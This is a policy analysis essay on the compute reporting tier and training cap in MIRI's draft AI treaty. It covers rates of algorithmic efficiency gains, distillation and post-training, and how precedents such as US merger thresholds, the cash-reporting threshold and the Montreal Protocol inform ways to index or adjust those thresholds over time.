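MIRI's estimate measures *catch-up*, or how quickly other developers can reproduce a known capability with less compute. A developer who is catching up can train on the output of stronger models and already knows the goal is achievable. The studies that find 3x and 6x try to measure how much better methods help at a given scale, so they are more relevant to developers trying to do something new. In 2025, Ho and colleagues even removed models they knew were distilled from larger ones.

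The right rate depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. If the danger is an ability that existing large models already have, such as helping with cyberattacks, the catch-up rate applies. MIRI's draft is mainly about superintelligence, which nobody has built and so nobody can copy. A rate of 3x to 10x seems more suitable for that, although a secret project could still use existing models to help train its own.

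In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, a model trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly four times MIRI's cap. MIRI's author predicted that a year later somebody would match its index score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The commenter, who thought the method exaggerated progress, predicted 3 × 10^23. Either run would fall within MIRI's band and be legal with the authority's approval. If the compute needed fell another 20x over the following year, the same score would take 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and no one would have to report the run. At the commenter's rate of about 13x, it would take 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, still just above the tier.

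The catch-up figures are probably too high, at least as measures of real ability. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and benchmark questions leak into training data. Picking the model with the lowest compute at each level also favours models with underestimated compute. Early versions of MIRI's analysis gave rates of around 200x because of errors of this kind in the database.

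The 3x figure is itself uncertain. In the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, correcting this assumption could make the estimate much higher or much lower, and a recalculation with newer data widened the confidence interval to 1.5x to 64x.

Drafters also have to account for efficiency gains before a treaty takes effect. Over two years, the longest delay MIRI imagined, gains of 3x a year would make a run of 10^24 FLOP equivalent to one with nine times the compute, while gains of 16x a year would make it equivalent to one with 256 times the compute. At the faster rate, the first legal run at the cap would match a 2025 run of about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs had probably only just passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026. A cap that looked cautious when drafted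 would then allow models as capable as the best ones at the time of drafting.

### What training compute misses

Both thresholds count training compute, so they don't capture improvements that add little to it, such as the post-training gains that Heim and Koessler describe. Epoch AI estimates that early *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering, gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. A single tenfold improvement uses up half the time that a hundredfold gap provides.

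Nobody knows how fast post-training is improving, because companies publish too little about the compute they spend on it. MIRI's estimate leaves that compute out because MIRI assumed it was under a tenth of the pre-training total for most of the models. This seems reasonable for models from 2023 and 2024 but less so for later reasoning models. If post-training uses more compute than MIRI assumed, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from uncounted compute.

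Distillation can save even more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train that model. On paper that is a 33-fold efficiency gain, or more than three years of progress at 3x a year. But a model that only imitates a larger one can't surpass it, so distillation alone only lets unreported runs approach the abilities of the best model available to copy. The security of existing large models is therefore important to a treaty that caps new ones.

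Developers can also use more compute when someone runs the model, by letting it reason for longer or try several answers. MIRI's author scored reasoning models at their highest setting, so recent models look efficient to train partly because they use more compute when answering. He defends this by arguing that extra thinking is cheap compared with the budgets of people who might misuse a model. In one study he cites, an AI-developed cyberattack cost about $24 per success. The commenter thought that costs do matter for the hardest tasks that models can now do. In either case, a developer just below the tier could make up for some missing training with more thinking time, and neither threshold would count it.

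### Whether small runs gain as much as large ones

The formula and nearly all the estimates use one rate for runs of all sizes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the current data and calls for efficiency estimates at several scales. In 2025, Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to check whether compute requirements were falling faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they acknowledged that they might be. If they are, runs too small to be reported would improve more slowly than the table suggests.

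*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this by training small models with old and new methods and comparing how much compute each needed for the same result. Most improvements since 2017 each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and by about the same factor at every scale. The big exception was the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with the size of the run, from 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP to 26x at 3 × 10^16.

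Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is their figure for the scale of notable models in 2023 and almost exactly MIRI's tier. They estimate that training at that scale became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1x a year, while the 2024 study estimated 22,000 times. Gains of 2.1x a year would offset a hundredfold gap in 6.2 years. At 10^16 FLOP, training might have become only 20 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

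The 2.1x figure is probably too low for current models. It leaves out post-training and most improvements in data, which Epoch AI's reviewer thinks may account for most of recent progress. It also depends on experiments that used 10^18 FLOP or less, so the researchers had to assume that the pattern continued over a further 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Their breakdown is more worrying for a treaty than their average. Two changes, the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and its training data, account for 88% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale). An average yearly rate can hide long periods of small improvements separated by rare jumps. Scher and colleagues cite a figure of 7.2x for the transformer, which would cut a 100x gap to 14x. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77x at 2017 compute levels, which would cut the same gap to 1.3x. Heim and Koessler expected the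 link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Another discovery like the transformer could weaken it within months, and a schedule based on the average rate would then be too late.

### Whether the leaders stay ahead under a cap

More efficient training also helps the developers that the authority can see, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues. The paper describes an access effect, which lets more people train a model of a given ability, and a performance effect, which gives everyone a better model from the compute they already have. Companies with the most compute therefore tend to reach new abilities first, so governments can learn about a dangerous ability from them and prepare before it spreads.

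Part of this argument still holds under a cap. As long as the thresholds stay fixed, the largest legal run uses g times as much compute as the largest unreported one. A developer training at the cap therefore reaches any new ability ln g / ln a years before one training just below the reporting threshold, if both have the same methods. The table above therefore also shows how long the authority has, after finding a worrying ability in a declared model, before it must expect the same ability in an undeclared one.

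The cap makes this head start much shorter, though. Without one, a company training with 10^27 FLOP uses 100,000 times the compute of a run at MIRI's tier, a lead of 10.5 years if training efficiency improves 3x a year. MIRI's cap reduces the lead to 4.2 years, but it also makes it illegal to train the more dangerous model.

If the largest existing models used 10^27 FLOP and training efficiency improved 3x a year, it would be 6.3 years before runs at MIRI's cap could match them. Until then, declared runs would mostly show that familiar abilities took less compute to reach. That is worth knowing, but it isn't the early warning about new abilities that Pilz, Heim and Brown had in mind.

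Their argument also assumes that the leaders use the best methods available. MIRI's draft deliberately prevents this by limiting declared runs to approved techniques, while someone breaking the research ban could use newer ones in runs too small to report. If those methods were more than a hundred times as efficient, the most capable new model in the world would be undeclared.

### Trying to slow the gains themselves

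MIRI's draft bans research into more efficient training because limiting compute alone would still let capabilities rise through better methods. Scher and colleagues point out that if training becomes 3x more efficient each year, the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

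According to MIRI, the whitelist of approved techniques would probably allow methods that existed before the agreement and exclude later ones. Such a whitelist makes a wide gap far more useful. Suppose a secret group makes training ten times more efficient. Without a whitelist, it could declare a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the cap, and get the equivalent of 2 × 10^24. If inspectors enforce the whitelist, the group has to stay below the reporting threshold of 10^22 to use its method, which gives it the equivalent of less than 10^23.

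MIRI wants the agreement to be able to last for decades. A hundredfold gap would survive 20 years without any change to the thresholds only if secret research improved efficiency by no more than 1.26x a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would halve every three years. It now halves about every eight months by the slowest of the three main estimates, and every three months by MIRI's median. A thousandfold gap would allow 1.41x a year, which is still less than half the historical rate.

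A ban might achieve a slowdown of that size. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could track them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Better data is also expensive. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than a billion dollars in revenue by 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a secret project would struggle to spend that much unnoticed.

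Gundlach and colleagues expect that compute limits could also substantially slow the discovery of better methods, because an improvement that matters at large scale can look modest in a small test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise suggests that some advances help only in large runs. A secret group limited to unreported runs might therefore discard its best idea. But Gundlach's team saw the transformer's growing advantage in experiments at least ten thousand times smaller than MIRI's reporting tier. They knew in advance what to look for, but a careful secret group could run the same kind of test on every idea it had.

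Banning new research would not stop the gains immediately, because developers would still be adopting methods that the whitelist allows. Much of the catch-up that MIRI measured may have come from companies applying what others had already worked out. Better data is also hard to whitelist. MIRI's ban would cover research into data as well as algorithms, but an inspector can recognise an unlisted algorithm in the training code more easily than an unusually well-chosen set of examples.

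The longer-term threat to the ban is AI that can do the research. MIRI thinks it plausible that AI systems will do frontier research on their own within a couple of years, and that the ban would be harder to verify if many people had such systems. A government can't interview copies of a model running on chips it hasn't found, the way it could interview ten thousand human researchers.

Yearly tests of models from the band would show only the progress made with approved methods. The authority would have no comparable measure of secret progress, so governments would have to guess its rate when deciding how long to trust an unchanged tier.

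## Adjusting the tier and the cap every year

Drafters could deal with this decay by writing into the agreement a published formula that adjusts both thresholds on a set date, which economists call *indexing*. American merger law has indexed its reporting thresholds for two decades, while the American rule on reporting large cash transactions has kept the same figure since 1972. Both rules, like a reporting tier, use a threshold to decide who must report to the government. But neither has a cap above its threshold, and a cap makes indexing much harder.

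### One factor for every merger threshold

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR) of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before a large merger or acquisition, then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. Congress amended the act in 2000 to set the lowest threshold at $50 million and require the FTC to adjust it every year for the change in gross national product (GNP), the total income of the country's residents. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, these adjustments start with the fiscal year after September 2004, so the first came in 2005. The threshold rose from $126.4 million in 2025 to $133.9 million on 17 February 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026).

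The act sets several thresholds for different purposes. According to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026), companies need not report a deal worth $133.9 million or less. For deals above that and up to $535.5 million, they generally must report only if one side has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, they must report regardless of their size, unless an exemption applies.

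The 2026 figures come from the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), and the 2005 figures come from the Commission's first notice under that title (2005).

| Original threshold | 2005 | 2026 | 2026 figure divided by original |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $53.1 million | $133.9 million | 2.68 |
| $100 million | $106.2 million | $267.8 million | 2.68 |
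| $200 million | $212.3 million | $535.5 million | 2.68 |

The FTC multiplies every threshold by the same factor, so the ratios between them never change. The highest threshold in the table was four times the lowest in 2000 and is still four times the lowest. A compute treaty could do the same. If I is the efficiency index, which starts at 1 and grows as training becomes more efficient, the thresholds after t years would be:

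cap = C / I(t)  and  tier = R / I(t)

Dividing the cap by the tier cancels out the index, so the gap stays at C/R and drafters would only have to choose it once.

The FTC also calculates each year's thresholds from the original ones, using the change in GNP since the year to September 2003, rather than adding a percentage to last year's thresholds. Rounding errors therefore cannot build up, and the next notice corrects for any revisions to the GNP data.

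The formula can also lower the threshold at a bad time. GNP fell during the recession that began in December 2007, and in 2010 the lowest threshold dropped from $65.2 million to $63.4 million. WilmerHale advised in *HSR Filing Thresholds Decrease for First Time* that the new figures would apply to any deal that closed after they took effect. Companies that had already agreed to a $64 million deal therefore had to report it if they had not closed by then. The statute required the FTC to make this change, even though it meant more companies had to file during a slump.

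When Congress rewrote the filing fees in 2022, it tied the fee schedule to two indexes. The deal sizes that determine the fee follow the change in GNP since September 2022, while the fees themselves follow consumer prices. By 2026 the size brackets had risen by about 17% and the highest fee by only 9%. The difference is harmless in a fee table, but the two official indexes drifted that far apart in just over three years.

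### The cash threshold that nobody indexed

American banks, casinos and money-transfer businesses must report any customer who pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The Treasury chose that figure in 1972. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, calculates in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if the Treasury had adjusted it for inflation. Without anyone deciding to widen it, the rule now covers transactions about a seventh as large, in real terms, as those it was written for.

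The number of reports rose from 12.9 million in the 2002 fiscal year to 20.9 million in 2023. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) counted 21.5 million in 2025. Inflation explains only part of the increase, because banks now use software that is better at adding up a customer's transactions. But GAO found that an indexed threshold would have cut the number by at least 90% in every year since 2014, and even a threshold of $20,000 would have cut it by 65% in 2023.

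In 2023, law enforcement agencies opened fewer than 3% of the reports that banks and others had filed over the previous ten years. They opened 3.4% of those above $50,000 and 2.2% of the rest.

Even so, GAO estimates that 76% of law enforcement agencies think a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime. The criminal investigation branch of the tax service agrees. Nearly half the cases it opened in the 2025 fiscal year had a main suspect with a cash report under $20,000, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*, and the IRS puts the median amounts in the reports it used at between $12,000 and $12,543. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because about two-thirds of all cash reports are for less than $20,000, so investigators would find many small ones in their files even if the size of a report were uninformative.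 But they do show how an agency comes to depend on the reports a threshold brings in.

The standard threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, 54 years after the Treasury chose it, although officials had had several chances to change it. FinCEN studied the question in 2004 and again in 2019, and Congress ordered another review that was due in January 2022. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025) would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A House committee sent its own bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), to the full House in March 2026. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel that the administration was moving towards relaxing the rule, as Jon Hill reported in *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their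 Customers* (2026) adds that the Treasury may also consider how long a bank has known a customer.

Inflation took 51 years to shrink the real value of the cash threshold by a factor of 7.3. If training becomes 3x more efficient every year, the effective compute at a fixed threshold grows by the same factor in about 22 months. Without adjustment, a compute cap therefore becomes too lax, whereas a cash threshold becomes too strict, which mainly creates extra paperwork.

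A fixed compute reporting tier gets worse over time in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more runs cross it each year, and banks complain of the same problem with their own reporting thresholds. As methods improve, runs below the tier also become more capable, a problem banks don't have.

### What a compute index would have to measure

Merging companies do not dispute the GNP figure the FTC uses to adjust its merger thresholds, though they may dislike the thresholds themselves. Government statisticians publish GNP for many other purposes, and no single company can noticeably change it. Nobody publishes an official figure for algorithmic efficiency, and the main estimates of its growth range from 3x to 60x a year.

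Drafters could avoid the measurement problem by choosing a rate in advance, for example by writing that both thresholds fall 3x every year. This is really a forecast and not an index, and nothing corrects it if it turns out to be wrong. If the thresholds fall by a factor of i each year while efficiency improves by a factor of a, the cap after t years is too high by:

error = (a / i)^t

If the schedule lowers the cap by 3x a year but the true gain is 6x a year, the cap is twice as high as it should be after one year, four times as high after two and eight times as high after three.

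| True yearly gain | Cap too high after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | correct | correct | correct |
| 6x | 2x | 4x | 8x |
| 10x | 3.3x | 11x | 37x |
| 16x | 5.3x | 28x | 152x |
| 60x | 20x | 400x | 8,000x |

A schedule that lowers the cap too slowly still helps. If the true gain is 6x a year, a fixed cap is 216 times too high after three years, while a cap that falls 3x a year is eight times too high. If the drafters had set the cap at a tenth of the dangerous level, that margin would last 1.3 years with the fixed cap and 3.3 years with the falling one.

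The schedule can also be too fast. If MIRI's research ban slowed all progress to 1.26x a year, training would be only about twice as efficient after three years. A 3x schedule would by then have lowered the cap 27-fold, more than 13 times further than needed to match the efficiency gain. Developers would lose a lot of harmless work, although a government that wanted a halt might not mind that much.

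A measured index would correct such errors, but it has other problems, the first of which is delay. The FTC's 2026 merger thresholds are based on GNP for the year that ended in September 2025, so the figures were four and a half months old when the thresholds took effect and will be more than 16 months old just before the next adjustment. This hardly matters for mergers, because GNP grows by a few per cent a year. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a compute cap based on figures that old would be 1.5 times too high at the start of each year and 4.6 times too high by the end.

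Adjusting more often would reduce the second number. Cutting by 3x a year is the same as cutting by about 24% every quarter or 9% every month. But developers need to know the limit before they reserve chips, and the authority would need new evidence every few months.

Corrections could also be abrupt. Suppose the treaty lowers the cap to 3.7 × 10^22 over three years at 3x a year, and the statisticians then conclude that the true rate was 6x. Recalculating from the original figure, as the FTC does, would give a cap of 4.6 × 10^21. The cap would drop eightfold in a day, and some runs that had needed only a report would become illegal. Drafters could limit how far a threshold may move at one time, but the cap would then stay at a level known to be too high until the correction was complete.

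The more awkward problem is that the regulated developers would supply the data, whereas merging companies don't calculate the GNP figures used to adjust merger thresholds. An index of training efficiency has to compare what models can do with how much compute their training took, and only developers know the amount of compute well. A company that wanted a higher cap could hold back its most efficient models or let them do badly on the tests. A few models would be enough, because the MIRI estimate depends on the handful of runs that reached each capability level with the least compute.

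### Thresholds that want to move in opposite directions

Both of the main merger thresholds are meant to identify deals that are large relative to the economy, so both should rise as the economy grows. A compute cap and a reporting tier may serve different purposes. If the cap is meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If drafters choose the tier to keep the number of reports manageable, as legislators have done with thresholds near the frontier, it has to rise as chips become cheaper and large runs more common.

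If the cap fell each year while the tier rose, the two thresholds would soon meet. Suppose the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls 3x a year, while the tier starts at 10^22 FLOP and rises 4x a year to keep pace with the historical growth of training runs. The gap would shrink by a factor of 12 each year, from 100x to about 8x after one year, and close after about 22 months. The treaty would then have no reporting band, even though each adjustment was sensible for its own purpose.

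Using the same factor for both thresholds prevents this, but then the tier can no longer be used to limit paperwork. The authority would have to control its workload in other ways, such as the lighter duties for small runs described earlier.

### Five rules over three years

The next table compares five ways of adjusting a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a tier of 10^22, assuming training becomes 3x more efficient every year. The last two columns give the compute that would have produced an equally capable model on the day the treaty began.

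| Rule | Cap after 3 years | Tier after 3 years | Gap | Best legal model, in starting-day compute | Best unreported model, in starting-day compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fixed | 10^24 | 10^22 | 100x | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Only the cap falls, 3x a year | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^22 | 3.7x | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Both fall, 3x a year | 3.7 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^20 | 100x | 10^24 | 10^22 |
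| Cap fixed, tier at 1% of last year's largest run | 10^24 | 10^22 if someone trains at the cap | 100x | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Experts lower both after testing models, a year behind | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 100x | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^22 |

If the tier and the cap both stay fixed, developers always know the limits, and the authority's workload changes only with the number of runs. But after three years, the best legal model is equivalent to one trained at the start with 27 times the capped compute. MIRI called its cap a gamble, and fixed thresholds would make that gamble riskier every year.

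If only the cap falls, the best legal model stays where it was, but the gap shrinks to 3.7x after three years, below the fivefold minimum. The authority would receive fewer reports, nearly all about runs close to the limit, and would have little notice of which developers would reach it next. Unreported models would also improve as much as if they had been trained with 27 times the compute on the starting day.

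**Both fall.** On paper this is the best of the five, because it keeps both the best legal model and the best unreported one at their original levels. But sixteen H100s, which need 7.3 days to reach the original tier, would reach the lowered tier of 3.7 × 10^20 in about six and a half hours. One H100 would reach it in just over four days. A run of that size would cost about $370 at the price per operation that MIRI gives for a run at its cap. MIRI chose 10^22 partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, but many would accidentally cross a tier this low.

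The same clusters could also reach the cap. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, would reach 3.7 × 10^22 in 27 days, instead of the two years they need for 10^24. To keep that at two years, governments would also have to lower the hardware limit 27-fold, to about 0.6 of an H100, which means registering individual chips. Inspectors can't get better at finding small clusters as fast as drafters can lower a threshold.

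The authority would also receive about five times as many reports, by the rule of thumb that each tenfold step down roughly triples them.

Tying the tier to the largest run so far is attractive because it could keep the number of reports steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that, without a cap, a tier at a tenth of the largest run would catch 14 to 16 new models a year. Under a cap, no legal run can be larger than the cap, so once a run reaches it, a tier at 1% of the largest run becomes a fixed tier. If inspectors approved runs so slowly that nobody trained above 10^23, the tier would drop to 10^21, and inspectors who were already behind would get more reports.

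The tier also depends on which runs the formula counts. If it counted models from before the treaty, some of which probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, the tier would start above the cap. If it counted illegal runs, a government that broke the cap would raise the reporting tier for everyone else. The rule suits an agreement with no cap, such as the one Daley imagines, or with a cap so high that nobody is near it. Even then, one developer could raise the tier for all the others by training a single very large model.

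**Expert decision after testing.** The technical body uses its yearly tests of models from the band to decide how far to lower both thresholds. The table assumes this process leaves the thresholds one year behind, so the cap is 3x too high.

The experts' cap looks worse than an automatic cut only because the table assumes that efficiency improves 3x a year, the rate used in the formula. If it improves 6x a year instead, the experts' cap is 6x too high after three years and the formula's is 8x too high. After five years, the experts' cap is still 6x too high, but the formula's is 32x too high. The experts' error stays the same size because they review the evidence every year, while the formula's error compounds. If efficiency improves 16x a year, the experts' cap is closer to the correct level than the formula's by the end of the second year.

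This comparison is generous to the experts. It assumes that they measure progress accurately, but their tests would show only progress made with approved methods. It also assumes that they act on what they find, but FinCEN's two studies of the cash threshold led to no change.

### Who may change the numbers

Existing laws and drafts give very different answers to this, and the most important difference is what happens when nobody acts.

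| Rule | Who starts a change | What has to happen next | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger thresholds | Nobody, since the statute sets the formula | FTC publishes, and the figures apply 30 days later | Thresholds still move |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Parliament or Council may object | 10^25 stays |
| California's SB 53 | State technology department | Legislature must pass a new law | 10^26 stays |
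| US AI diffusion rule, rescinded | Nobody, since better open models raise the line | None | Line still moves |
| Montreal Protocol | Any member country | Vote of the members | Current schedule stays |
| MIRI's draft | Technical body | Council may veto | 10^22 and 10^24 stay |

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lasts 30 days, and the agreement's governing council can then veto it. This is the fastest procedure in the table, and it suits a discovery like the transformer, which could use up most of the gap within months. Its weakness is that if the council vetoes an emergency cut to the cap, the old cap returns even though the technical body thinks it unsafe.

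The European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to update the threshold of 10^25 FLOP when technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, makes it necessary. The Commission does this through a *delegated act*, a rule it writes under powers granted by the law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object and can extend that period by three more. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law, but the old one stays in place until the Commission acts.

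California's SB 53 gives officials less power. The state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes, but only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold. This may be adequate for a law that requires safety plans and incident reports, but a cap would become less protective with every session in which legislators put other business first.

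The American *AI diffusion rule*, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have restricted exports of the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted any model less powerful than the best downloadable one, so its threshold would in effect have risen as open models improved. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. The exemption makes sense for exports, because there is little point in guarding a model when a better one is freely available. A similar exemption would weaken a training cap, because each new open model would be a reason to let everyone train something larger.

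The closest international precedent for a falling cap is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by *adjustment*. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote of those voting, as long as that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every member after six months without ratification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

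The members used this power quickly. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main group of chemicals, by the late 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 changed that to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date to 1996. Panels of scientists reviewed the evidence at least every four years, and the countries could respond to worsening evidence without reopening the treaty.

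Two features of the Montreal Protocol would be worth copying in a compute treaty. It started with a schedule of cuts, so limits kept falling even when the members agreed on nothing new, and it let a large majority speed up the schedule, even for countries that voted against the change. The voting rule is harder to copy, because a compute treaty led by the United States and China could hardly bind either against its will. The ozone negotiators also had substitutes for the chemicals and could measure the result in the atmosphere, but secret training methods cannot be detected that way.

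Treaty drafters might borrow a smaller tool from FinCEN, an American financial regulator that can temporarily lower the cash-reporting threshold in particular places. Its current order, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026), requires money-transfer businesses in certain ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Each order lasts at most 180 days, but FinCEN has kept issuing new ones since early 2025, so a temporary rule can last a long time. A compute authority could similarly lower the tier temporarily for one kind of run, such as runs that use a newly discovered technique, without sending inspectors to every small project.

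### Formula or judgement

An automatic formula helps most when nobody wants to take responsibility for a change. The merger thresholds moved in 2010 because the change didn't need anyone's agreement, while the cash threshold has stayed the same because changing it does. The companies and countries that want a higher compute cap will have money and good lawyers. Under a formula, they would have to win a vote to stop the cap from falling, whereas if each reduction needed a vote, they would only have to delay it. The formula's advantage is even larger when two governments can each block a decision, because any difficult vote will most likely end in deadlock.

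The case for using judgement is that a formula would follow a rate of progress that nobody knows. A steady rate also fits badly with how progress seems to happen, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 to two discoveries. A 3x schedule would have pushed the thresholds too low after years of small improvements, and would leave them far too high for years after a large jump.

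Most of the disagreement is about which error is worse, and that depends on the threshold. A cap that is too low prevents some harmless research, while one that is too high could allow the kind of model the treaty exists to prevent. This favours a formula for the cap, with a rate nearer the middle of the estimates than the bottom. If the tier falls too far, however, the authority can no longer enforce it. A tier that fell sixfold each year would be 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP after three years, which 16 H100s reach in about 49 minutes. Much ordinary computing would then have to be reported, and people would stop taking the rule seriously.

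The two methods can be combined by making the formula the default and allowing departures from it. Both thresholds would fall by a set factor every year, recalculated from the original figures. The technical body could speed up the fall at once if its tests found faster progress, but slowing it would require both the United States and China to agree. MIRI's council veto would apply only to changes that loosened a threshold. If the two governments disagreed, the stricter number would stay in place, so the government that wanted a higher cap would have a reason to produce evidence instead of waiting.

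Governments might not sign such a treaty, because each would be accepting cuts that it could not later stop on its own. A country that expects to lead in AI has the most to lose. Drafters could offer an expiry date, after which the cuts would continue only if both sides renewed the schedule, but a reluctant government could then end the cuts by doing nothing.

The tier would need a floor in any case. Below some level, inspectors could no longer tell whether anybody was obeying the reporting rule, and lowering the tier further would only increase the number of violators. If drafters set the floor at 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 performs in about four days, a tier that fell threefold each year would reach it after three years. The cap would keep falling and would reach the floor a little over four years after that.
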